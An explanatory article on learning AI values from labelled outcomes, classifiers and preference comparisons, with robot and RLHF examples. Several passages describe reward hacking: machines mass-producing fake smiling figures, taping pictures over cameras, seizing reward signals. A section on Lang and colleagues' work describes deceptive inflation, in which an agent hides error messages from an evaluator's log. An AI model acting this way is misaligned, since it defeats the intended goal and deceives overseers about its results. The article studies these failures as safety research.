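# Learning Values from Labelled Outcomes

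## Learning what to value from labelled outcomes

Value learning is the branch of AI safety research that studies how an artificial agent could learn its goals from people instead of having programmers write them out in full. One method uses labelled examples. A teacher, who may be one person or a group, labels a set of outcomes, which are states or courses of events that the agent's actions could bring about. A label may be "good" or "bad", a grade, or a preference for one outcome over another. A learning algorithm fits a classifier to the labels, and the agent then tries to bring about outcomes that the classifier rates highly.

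Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called this approach inductive value learning in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015). He compared it to recognising cats in videos. Writing a correct rule for this is difficult if not impossible, but engineers can write a program that learns to recognise cats from labelled pictures. Soares suggested that a system could learn values the same way, from labelled outcomes. People cannot spell out everything they want, but they can often tell a good outcome from a bad one when they see it.

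Soares points out that the comparison with a cat recogniser is loose in one place. A value learner has to sort outcomes rather than images, and it is much less clear what a data set of outcomes would look like.

### How the agent works

For example, the owner of a household robot might want tidy rooms. She could photograph rooms in various states and label each photograph good or bad, without writing any rules about things like socks.

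Following Soares's sketch, the robot has four parts. The first is a world model, which represents the current state of the house and predicts what the robot's actions would cause. If the robot considers moving a mug from the sofa to the cupboard, the world model predicts the room that would result. The second is the owner's labels, which must change how the robot rates outcomes. When she marks a photograph of clothes on the floor as bad, the robot should lower its ratings of similar rooms. The third is an outcome classifier, which takes a description or image of an outcome and returns the probability that the teacher, here the owner, would call it good. The robot needs the classifier to rate rooms she never saw, because she will label a few hundred at most and it could bring about vastly more. The fourth is a decision rule, which picks the action that leads to the best-rated outcome.

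Soares gives no formula, but the usual way to make that last step precise, when the world model can only offer probabilities, is to choose the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, f(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the world model's probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $f(o)$ is the classifier's output for that outcome. Suppose that if the robot puts some toys on a shelf, there is a 0.9 chance of a room that the classifier rates 0.95 and a 0.1 chance of a broken lamp, which it rates 0.2. This action scores 0.875. Sweeping the toys under the bed can't break the lamp and leaves the room looking just as tidy in a photograph, so it scores 0.95 and the robot does that instead.

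A policy is any rule for choosing actions. The policy above compares predicted outcomes when it chooses an action. In many systems, engineers instead train a policy in advance, using the classifier's output as the reward. They then usually call the classifier a reward model.

### Why not write the goal down?

Learning values from labelled outcomes is worth the effort only if programmers can't write the goal directly in code. Soares thinks they can't, at least for a machine much more intelligent than its makers, because any goal short enough to write leaves out most of what people care about. For example, in 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a machine for finding new regularities in its own experience, in the hope that this would lead to curiosity and creativity. Soares describes an easier way for the machine to collect the reward. It could build a device that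 encrypts a long stretch of very regular data, observe the random-looking output, and then have the device reveal the key. The data would then compress to almost nothing, and the machine could repeat the process for more reward without discovering anything.

His other example, a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, already contains a trained classifier. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) distrusted fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, and worried about a superintelligent lawyer hunting for loopholes in them. He wanted machines to have emotions that would guide their learning. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then use the trained recogniser as the source of reward for a more intelligent machine, which would also learn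 to predict future human happiness.

Soares objects that the machine would get the most reward from mass-producing cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. He imagines a space of possible outcomes whose three axes are the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience lies in one small region of this space, where the happy-looking objects are people about two metres tall whose lives matter. Within that region, more happy faces means more happy people. But the goal as written rewards only the number of objects. The highest numbers require very small objects, and the smallest objects that can mimic a smile have little or no moral worth. An agent that maximises the number would therefore push average size and moral worth to levels nobody would choose.

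Soares compares this to a theorem of linear programming, which says that the maximum of a linear objective lies at a corner of the permitted region. This is only an analogy, as he says, and it applies only if the search is strong enough to leave the familiar region. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimising only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Patching does not help much, because each patch closes one route to a high count while the machine continues to maximise the count. If real humans are required, the machine drugs them, and if drugs are then forbidden, it stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains.

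Even quite weak optimisers can find solutions their designers didn't have in mind. In a 2002 experiment that Soares cites, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines.

Hibbard's proposal was a bit better defended than it appears in Soares's summary. He had warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. His model was a mother who values each of her children. A machine that cared about particular existing people would gain nothing from figurines, but Hibbard did not explain how to build one that did.

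Hibbard also spent years disputing an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that became MIRI, who had asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called this contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) answered that the machine could easily tell the two apart, but would still have to classify the smiley as something to value or not, and training examples that include no such object don't settle which. I think Yudkowsky has the better argument.

 

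In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard conceded a different flaw, that the machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face charge, which he now called moot. Soares overstates the concession by citing this note as Hibbard's acknowledgement of the animatronics problem. The flaw Hibbard conceded is arguably worse, because even with a perfect recogniser the machine would alter real people, who really would register as happy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) still argues that no set of rules can describe human values adequately and that machines should learn them statistically.

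One part of the case for value learning is now dated, because large language models can judge many described situations much as people would. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett asked whether GPT-4's grasp of human values shows that specifying them is easier than MIRI had thought. He reports MIRI's researchers as replying that the hard part was always getting a machine to care about human values, not to understand them. Soares's paper partly supports that reply. It notes that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not give up contraceptives, so a machine could likewise understand its makers' intentions without being motivated by them. But the paper also treats the content of the ratings as an open problem, and a model that already knows a lot about human judgement is a substantial help with that.

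### Inferred values and observed rewards

A machine can also learn values from behaviour instead of labelled outcomes. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised in 2000, the agent watches someone act and infers what reward function that person seems to be maximising. The household robot would watch its owner clean and infer what she wants. She doesn't have to provide labels, but the robot needs a theory of how her behaviour relates to her values. Without one, it may wrongly infer from a sink full of dishes that she wants them there.

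Soares sees a large potential gain in modelling the person, because the agent could cover the full complexity of human values without a perfectly composed training set. He also expects progress on this approach to be harder, and he finds a gap in the existing formal versions, which define preferences over observations. For example, suppose an operator's friend must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. In both cases it reports that the friend is safe. The second option is better judged by what the operator sees, but hardly anyone who knew the facts would prefer it.

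The same gap causes trouble for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a reward signal and learns to get more of it. For example, the owner might press a button whenever a room looks tidy. Soares objects that a sufficiently intelligent agent behaves as intended only until it can take control of the signal. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of a machine rewarded for seeing paperclips, which could tape a picture of paperclips in front of its camera. Petersen also relays the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that such a machine never learns new final values. Its reward function stays fixed, and it learns which things are useful for getting reward.

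Soares therefore insists that goals should concern outcomes. If the robot rates the rooms it predicts its plans will produce, a plan to tape a photograph of a tidy room over its lens should score badly, because the room would still be untidy. Hibbard (2011) had already proposed the same order of work in *Model-based Utility Functions*, first inferring a model of the environment and then computing utility from it.

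This mostly shifts the difficulty, because the owner labelled photographs and the robot has to work out that she meant the rooms. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe training a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and a human who presses a button. A rock of the right weight behind a realistic picture of a sandwich would fit the training data as well as a sandwich does, provided it fooled the human. One could instead attach the labels directly to states of the world model, but Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) calls that brittle, since the model may later change its basic categories. For example, a classifier that counts carbon atoms is useless in a model without atoms.

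### A robot that tidies tables

Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, built a robot arm close to the imagined one. It tidies tables without a target picture to copy. They designed 413 templates for tidy arrangements by hand in a simulator, and a program then scattered the objects one at a time, producing 224,225 scenes. The scattering also determined the labels. In each sequence of five scenes, the tidy one scores 1, and the others score 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 as the mess grows.

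An image classifier learned to predict these scores. To plan, the robot searches for a sequence of moves that leads to a high score. It predicts how the table would look after each move by shifting the object's image to its new place, then uses the classifier to score the predicted picture. On real tables, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials.

Other robots learn from coarser labels. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence labels each whole attempt at a task as a success or a failure. A network learns from those labels to predict how many steps remain until success and to give failed attempts a large negative value.

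The labels in the table experiment are indirect evidence of the teacher's values. Each score records how many random moves separate a scene from a designed arrangement, and nobody graded the half-scattered tables individually. When 17 people later rated a sample of scenes from 1 to 5, their ratings rose with the classifier's score, though they disagreed more about the tidier scenes.

Kee and colleagues tested whether the classifier generalised beyond the labelled outcomes it learned from, using scenes that included unfamiliar objects and arrangements. Of the scenes it scored above 0.85, the cut-off for "tidy", 92.2% were fully tidy by the data set's labels. Roughly one in thirteen was therefore a false positive, a bad outcome rated as good. The classifier's scores also often failed to reflect what objects are for, which matters on a dining table, where people seem to want the cutlery placed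 for use.

The 92.2% figure was measured on scenes that a scattering program made. The robot makes its own scenes and picks them for their scores, so it may run into the classifier's mistakes more often than it would with the program's scenes. The 85% success rate can't be used to check this, because success required a score above 0.85 from the same classifier. In a more informative test, done in simulation, Kee and colleagues let 17 people rearrange scenes from several planners until they were satisfied. On average, people moved objects a total of 57 cm per scene for this planner, against 65 cm and 88 cm for two earlier methods.

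## How labels become a classifier and a reward

A program supplied the scores that trained the table-tidying robot. When a person supplies the labels instead, the usual procedure is short, and robotics laboratories still follow it in 2026. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) describes a version from the chip company NVIDIA, for tasks such as pushing a memory stick into its socket on a computer's main board. Before the robot starts to learn, an operator steers it with hand controls and holds down a button whenever the stick is properly seated. Camera frames from those moments count as good and all others as bad, which gives about 1,500 good images and 3,000 bad ones per task. The operator includes near misses, such as a stick that is only half in or in the wrong slot, because a classifier is most likely to accept these by mistake.

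These images train a neural network as the outcome classifier. Its output for a state $s$, here just what the cameras show at one moment, is $p(\text{good}\mid s)$. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum_n \Big[\, y_n \log p(\text{good}\mid s_n) + (1-y_n)\log\big(1-p(\text{good}\mid s_n)\big) \Big]$$

where $y_n$ is 1 if the operator labelled image $n$ good and 0 otherwise. Only one of the two terms applies to any given image. If the operator labelled an image good and the network gives it 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the network gives it 0.01, the loss is 4.61, so confident mistakes are expensive.

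In the last step, the robot practises by reinforcement learning, with rewards computed from the classifier's scores.

Language-model developers use the same construction to train outcome verifiers. An outcome verifier takes a question and a complete solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. If the developers know the right answers, a program can label the solutions. Developers can then use the verifier to pick the best of many attempted solutions, or use its output as a reward. The labels cover only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning is still labelled good.

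### Why the reward is a logarithm

The simplest reward would be the probability itself. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, used its logarithm instead:

$$r(s) = \log p(\text{good}\mid s)$$

The agent's reward is about −0.11 for a state that the classifier scores at 0.9, −0.69 for one at 0.5, and −4.61 for one at 0.01. Each reward is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that the classifier would have had on that state if the teacher had labelled it good.

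The logarithm matters most before the first success. Suppose a robot that has never managed to push a mug onto a coaster makes three attempts, and the classifier rates their end states 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. As plain probabilities, these rewards differ by less than 0.01, which is easily lost in the noise of training. As logarithms, they are −9.21, −6.91 and −4.61. Each tenfold improvement adds 2.30 to the reward, as much as going from 0.1 to 1, so the differences are large enough to rank the failed attempts.

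This works only if the classifier's output rises on the way to the goal. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) say in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that it often does, but that a neural network's output can also jump abruptly from bad to good. They smoothed their classifier's output with mixup, which trains the network on blended images. A blend of 70% of a good photograph and 30% of a bad one gets the label 0.7.

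Fu and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for using the logarithm of the probability as the reward. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Maximising the total therefore resembles maximising the probability that the state is good at every moment of the attempt, though the full derivation adds a bonus for keeping the actions varied. Very bad moments lower the total sharply, with one moment at 0.01 lowering it as much as about 44 moments at 0.9.

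Using the logarithm also changes which gambles the agent takes. In the earlier example of the household robot, putting the toys on the shelf carried a small risk of breaking a lamp and had an average rating of 0.875. The robot would therefore prefer it to an action that is certain to lead to a room rated 0.82. If the robot averages logarithms instead, the shelf scores −0.207 and the certain action scores −0.198, so the robot chooses the certain action. An engineer who switches to the logarithm to speed up training also makes the robot more averse to risk, although none of the owner's labels concerned risk.

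### Grades and comparisons

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether labels finer than success or failure help. They trained a vision-language model, a network that accepts images or video along with text, to predict one of three things about a robot's attempt: whether it succeeded, how far it got on a continuous scale, or how far it got as a grade from 1 to 5. Policies trained on either prediction of progress improved nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, but policies trained on predicted success or failure did much worse.

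The true signal in that experiment was a yes or no, so the coarseness of the label can't be the whole problem. The classifier's mistakes probably matter more, because a wrong yes or no flips the entire reward, while a grade that is off by one shifts it by a quarter of the range. Lee and colleagues chose grades because people can give them more consistently than points on a continuous scale.

Grades need a fixed meaning, so Lee and colleagues wrote a rubric. A 1 means no relevant change, a 4 means that a single minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means that the final state satisfies everything in the instruction. Using the grade directly as a reward assumes that the step from 4 to 5 is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2. This is false for inserting a memory stick, because the stick doesn't work until it makes electrical contact.

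With comparisons, the teacher needs no scale at all. She looks at two outcomes, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one. The standard way to learn from her choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The value model gives each outcome a score $r$, and the probability that she prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

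If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that she picks $A$. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before, which raises the probability of the choices she made. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful, usually fits its reward model this way.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as 2 and 1, so comparisons can show that one outcome is better than another, but not that either is good. Singh and colleagues also raise a practical objection. Early in training, a robot's attempts may all be equally poor, so a teacher has little basis for choosing between them. They note that a well-known earlier system needed about a thousand human comparisons, even in simulation. Their own robots needed 80 example images and at most 75 further labels per task.

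### Learning from good examples only

A teacher often supplies only good outcomes. The owner of the household robot can photograph her tidy living room 80 times, but recording every way it could be untidy would take far longer. A classifier trained only on the tidy photographs would reach the lowest possible loss by giving every image a probability of 1, so it also needs other images for contrast.

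The choice of contrast affects what the classifier learns. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, show this with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{good}\mid s) = \frac{p_U(s\mid \text{good})}{p_U(s)}\; p_U(\text{good})$$

The subscript $U$ stands for the user, and $p_U(s)$ is how often the user's activity leads to state $s$. Suppose half the owner's photographs show toys on a shelf and half show toys in a box. If she used the shelf and the box equally often, they are equally likely to satisfy her. But if she used the box ten times as often and was usually unhappy with the result, the shelf is ten times as likely to satisfy her as the box, even though the photographs are the same.

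Eysenbach and colleagues point out that earlier methods relied on an unstated assumption that the user visits each state as often as the robot does. In their example, a person mostly puts things away at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. Under this assumption, the robot would infer that high shelves are more satisfactory, when the person merely found them easier to reach.

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes its negative examples from the robot's own experience. The algorithm trains a classifier to separate the teacher's examples from the states that the current policy visits. It then improves the policy using the classifier's reward, collects the states that the new policy visits, and retrains the classifier with these as negatives. Luo, Hu and colleagues built VICE into a widely available software package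 for robot learning. Their paper, *SERL* (2024), explains that a policy may discover bad states that fool the classifier, and that VICE makes those states negative examples as soon as the policy visits them.

In the original version the classifier judges a state $s$ together with an action $a$, and has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes the action, and $p(s,a)$ is a learned estimate of the probability that the event the teacher wants occurs. The reward is $\log p(s,a)$, not the logarithm of $D$.

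A policy that succeeds will fill the negatives with good outcomes. Once the policy behaves just like the teacher's examples, the two terms in the denominator are equal and $D$ is 1/2, so the classifier can no longer tell the robot's successes from the teacher's. Perfect success therefore produces an output of 0.5, which doesn't mean that the teacher would be undecided about the outcome.

Simpler versions leave out the actions and use the natural logarithm of the classifier's output as the reward. If training draws equally from the examples and the robot's experience, the best possible output for a state is its frequency among the examples divided by the sum of its frequencies in both sets. If the classifier overrates a bad state, the rating falls towards 0 after the robot visits it, because that state never appears among the examples. A good state that is equally common in both sets stays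 at 0.5 and earns a reward of about −0.69. Good outcomes therefore keep a higher rating than bad ones, even though many of the negatives are mislabelled.

Suppose the robot tidies the room well, but into an arrangement the owner never photographed. By the same arithmetic, the ideal classifier would rate this outcome as low as a mess, because its frequency among the examples is 0. A real network will rate it somewhat higher if it resembles the photographs. But VICE has no way to learn that an unfamiliar outcome is good, because it receives no new labels and treats every state the robot reaches as a negative example.

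Singh and colleagues tested these methods on a real arm, using 80 photographs of success for each task and 10 evaluation trials. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box, or slide a book into any free slot on a shelf. With a classifier trained once in advance, it failed every trial on all three tasks. With a modified VICE, which reused old experience and needed no examples of actions, it succeeded in 0% of the mug trials, 100% of the cloth trials and 60% of the book trials. When the robot could also ask a person to label a few dozen of its own states, it succeeded in every trial. The negatives from experience clearly helped, but 80 photographs were often too few for reliable success.

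### Predicting success in advance

All these classifiers judge the present state, and a separate learning algorithm has to work out which earlier actions led there. Eysenbach and colleagues merged the two jobs. Their method, recursive classification of examples, trains a classifier $C(s,a)$ to distinguish situations that later lead to success from situations in general. They weight the two groups so that Bayes' rule gives

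$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = p(\text{success later}\mid s,a)$$

An output of 0.2 means a 25% chance of future success, and an output of 0.5 means certainty. (The chance is discounted, so later successes count for less.)

Nobody labels situations by what happens later, so the method builds those labels from its own predictions. It trains the classifier towards 1 on the teacher's success examples. For any other step in the robot's experience, it computes the ratio $w = C/(1-C)$ from the classifier's output $C$ at the next state, then trains the current output towards $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$, where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. If $w$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is 0.31, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.45, nine tenths of the next state's ratio. Predictions of success therefore spread backwards, one step at a time, from the examples to the actions that lead towards them.

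The policy takes the actions with the highest $C$. In simulation, this solved tasks that earlier methods, including VICE, could not, such as picking up a hammer and knocking in a nail. The drawback for value learning is that $C$ depends on both what the teacher wants and what the current policy can achieve. A low output may mean that the teacher would dislike the result or that the robot isn't yet skilled enough to succeed. The method also leaves no separate outcome classifier to test on new outcomes.

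### Rating states the robot has not tried

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) addresses the opposite problem to a fooled classifier, where the classifier is accurate but gives the robot no useful reward. In its maze example, the robot starts in one corner and the examples of success lie in the opposite corner. A well-trained classifier separates the two easily, and it may place the boundary anywhere between them. The probability of success may then be practically zero, and equally so, everywhere the robot can reach at first, so even its logarithm doesn't show the robot which way to go.

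MURAL replaces the classifier with a more cautious one. To rate a state, it adds the state to the training data with the label "good" and fits a classifier, then does the same with the label "bad". If both labels fit the rest of the data equally well, the rating is 1/2. If many similar states are labelled "bad", the rating is low. Refitting twice for every state would be too slow, so Li and colleagues trained a network in advance to need only one small adjustment each time.

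When no state resembles any other, they prove that the rating has a simple form:

$$p(\text{good}\mid s) = \frac{G(s)+1}{N(s)+G(s)+2}$$

$G(s)$ counts how often the state appears among the teacher's examples, and $N(s)$ counts the robot's visits to it. A state that appears in neither gets a probability of 1/2. After eight visits it gets 1/10, and after 98 visits 1/100. The robot therefore moves away from places it has tried and towards new ones. When states resemble one another, it favours new states that look like the examples. MURAL uses this probability directly as the reward, rather than its logarithm.

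In simulated mazes and robot tasks, MURAL learned faster than VICE, which tended to get stuck at points that were close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. MURAL's classifier is "cautious" only in the sense that it avoids extreme probabilities, and the robot it trains is not wary at all. By the formula, the robot gets a reward of 1/2 for a flooded kitchen it has never seen, far more than for an ordinary untidy room it has visited 98 times. Rewarding unfamiliar states this way works well for exploring a simulated maze but badly for exploring a house.

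### One reward model for many tasks

Johannsmeier and Narang still train a separate classifier for each task. Other groups now want a single reward model that takes a video and a written instruction and judges whether the robot did as asked. They mainly lack examples of failure, because public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from videos of robots succeeding at tasks. For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot, language models generated other instructions that the video would not satisfy, such as cleaning the pot. The pipeline also cut successful videos short, so that the task was visibly unfinished. Another model checked the grades. Including some real failures that people had graded, the training set had about 45,000 examples, and Lee and colleagues used it to train two sizes of RoboReward.

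The larger model was off by 0.665 of a grade on average across 2,831 test videos, whose grades a person had checked. This was the lowest error of the 22 models tested, though GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, came close at 0.691. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. The larger model's accuracy also varied, with an error of 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot. The average probably understates every model's error a little, because the checker threw out any example whose grade seemed doubtful. It also counts a grade that is too low the same as one that is too high, although only a grade that is too high can produce a false positive.

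In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) combine all the kinds of label in one model. They label each frame of a successful demonstration by its place in the video, so a frame halfway through counts as half done. This is crude, since a robot may spend most of a video reaching for an object and finish the task in the last second. They also label the final frame as a success and the earlier ones as not yet successful. Progress is hard to define for failed attempts, so they rely on comparisons for those. They train the model to rank a success above a failure at the same task, a video that matches the instruction above one that doesn't, and a video playing forwards above one that partly runs backwards. Nobody has to judge these pairs individually. The model compares the two videos directly instead of scoring each one by the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward comes from the model's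 estimate of progress.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on new videos from three institutions, measuring how well its final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. On a scale from −1 (fully reversed order) to 1 (perfect order), Robometer scored 0.64 (0.66 in the paper's text). If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer scored only 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so much of its lead came from its own training data. Training on comparisons also helped. A version trained only on progress labels scored 0.31, adding comparisons without failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

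Some researchers skip the training altogether. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses an unmodified vision-language model and asks it only whether the robot has succeeded. The reliability of such a judge depends on what the camera captures. *FailBench* (2026) tested vision-language models on robot attempts in which most of the failures had occurred naturally. The models did very well when success depended on visible movement. On assembly tasks where success depends on parts making contact, no model got above 0.60 in balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.50. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success.

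### Confidence thresholds

A cheap remedy for this leaning is to demand more confidence before counting an outcome as good. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, needed one because they trained a robot policy partly on imagined attempts. A learned world model generated videos of the robot at work, a vision-language model picked out the successes, and the policy learned to imitate those. Every false positive would therefore teach the robot to copy a failure. Guo and colleagues checked the model's plain yes-or-no answers against their own labels for 40 attempts:

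| | Model answered yes | Model answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 15 | 7 |
| Actual failure | 8 | 10 |

The model accepted 8 of the 18 failed attempts, and these made up about a third of the 23 attempts it accepted. Guo and colleagues then accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report that false positives fell substantially.

A stricter threshold can only increase the number of real successes that the model rejects. This matters little for Guo and colleagues, because their world model can always simulate more attempts. It matters more when the threshold defines the reward for a robot that is still learning. Johannsmeier and Narang give a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise, so states at 0.84 and 0.01 get the same reward, and the robot loses the guidance that the logarithm provided. They make up for this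 with 20 human demonstrations per task and an operator who steps in when the robot goes wrong.

A threshold also filters out only mistakes that the classifier makes with low confidence. A half-inserted memory stick rated 0.99 passes any practical threshold, and a policy in training may well learn to reach such states. Johannsmeier and Narang's near misses address this problem, since training the classifier on a few hundred labelled pictures of half-inserted sticks can lower that rating.

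## What the labels are assumed to reveal about the teacher's values

A classifier trained on labels predicts, at best, how the teacher would label new outcomes. An agent that treats those predictions as her values relies on five further assumptions: that she has settled values about the outcomes, that she sees the outcomes themselves, that her mistakes are random, that her values do not change, and, if there are several teachers, that engineers can pool their labels. Each assumption is sometimes false, and the damage depends on which one fails.

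### Settled values

People answer questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart answered essentially at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this and later research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They may choose A over B and then rate B higher on a scale, or respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate".

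Suppose the owner of the household robot has no view on whether books should be arranged by colour, and labels photographs of such shelves good about half the time. The ideal classifier gives these photographs 0.5. It would also give them 0.5 if she loved the arrangement in some moods and hated it in others. The agent can't tell these cases apart, and with only one label per photograph, a real network may fit the randomness in her labels.

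Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept that a teacher who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that engineers can reasonably train on. But they object that the same percentage can come from a teacher who has no preference or who responds to the wording of the question. They expect settled preferences mainly where one option is clearly better. A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) fits this. Ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on choices marked "much better", which gives cleaner data but leaves out the close calls.

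A teacher may also have no ranking even after thinking hard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may prefer neither and also deny that they are equally good. If they were equal, adding a hundred dollars to one option would make her prefer it, and it doesn't. The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent this. If she picks each option half the time, it gives them the same score, and an agent using the scores would then choose whichever option came with the extra hundred dollars.

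### Seeing the outcome

In Soares's case of the hidden friend, the operator judges a report instead of an outcome. She hears that her friend is safe whether the machine rescued the friend or spent the money on her instead.

Suppose the operator values her friend's safety at 10, the friend's abandonment at −10 and the extra money at 1. When the machine reports that the friend is safe, she is 95% sure the report is true. She therefore estimates the rescue's value at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9. She estimates the abandonment's value at 10, because she gets the same report plus the money, although it is really worth −9. She labels the abandonment as better even though she isn't confused about her own values. She would prefer the rescue only if the unexplained money lowered her confidence in the report below 90%.

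Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a theory. Their evaluator sees some evidence $x$ and forms a belief $B(o\mid x)$ about which outcome $o$ produced it. If $R(o)$ is her true value for an outcome, she compares options by

$$\hat R(x) = \sum_o B(o\mid x)\,R(o)$$

Standard RLHF treats the teacher as if she had seen the outcomes. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns $\hat R$, and the best policy under $\hat R$ is the one that produces the best-looking evidence.

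Lang and colleagues define two ways such a policy can go wrong, both relative to a truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better to the evaluator and makes her overestimate its results more. In overjustification, it makes her underestimate its results less but achieves less real value. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence.

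Their examples involve an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. In the first, the agent can keep error messages out of the log. If a package is missing from the log, the agent may have skipped it, or it may have failed to install it and hidden the error. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will train the agent to hide its errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default. An evaluator who suspects that a missing entry means the agent skipped the work ends up with an agent that produces long logs she would rather not read. Vision-language judges like those in *FailBench*, which tended to report success when the evidence was unclear, resemble the evaluator in the first example.

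Engineers could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Standard RLHF missed the truly best policy in all four test cases, and the corrected version found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because several sets of values can fit the evaluator's choices equally well even when the learner knows her beliefs.

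In the hidden friend example, the operator's choices depend only on the average 0.95 × R(safe) + 0.05 × R(abandoned), which is 9. Values of 8 for safety and 28 for abandonment also average 9. An operator with those appalling values would give the same labels if she only ever saw reports that the friend is safe. Lang and colleagues prove that, where no such ambiguity exists, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But nobody has an exact model of a real evaluator's beliefs, and Lang and colleagues point out that people don't form beliefs about the whole state of the world in complex situations.

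### Random and systematic errors

Random mistakes do fairly little harm. If the owner mislabels one photograph in ten, regardless of what it shows, the ideal classifier gives good rooms 0.9 and bad rooms 0.1, so good rooms still score higher. The Bradley-Terry formula also allows for mistakes, and treats them as more likely when the options are close in value. The usual extension to other kinds of choice, called Boltzmann rationality, gives each option $c$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(c)}$, where $U(c)$ is its expected value to the person choosing. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks the best option.

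Systematic mistakes don't average out. If the owner never notices damp patches on the ceiling, she will label damp rooms good every time, and more labels will only make the classifier more confident that she likes them.

One mild problem is that grades reflect a teacher's habits in using the scale as well as the teacher's values. When experts graded aesthetic quality from 1 to 5 in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), their average grades ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert used the extreme grades 10% of the time and another used them 81% of the time. If only one expert graded each image, the grade would depend heavily on who that was. Asking experts to compare images avoids part of this problem. The correlation between an expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with grades.

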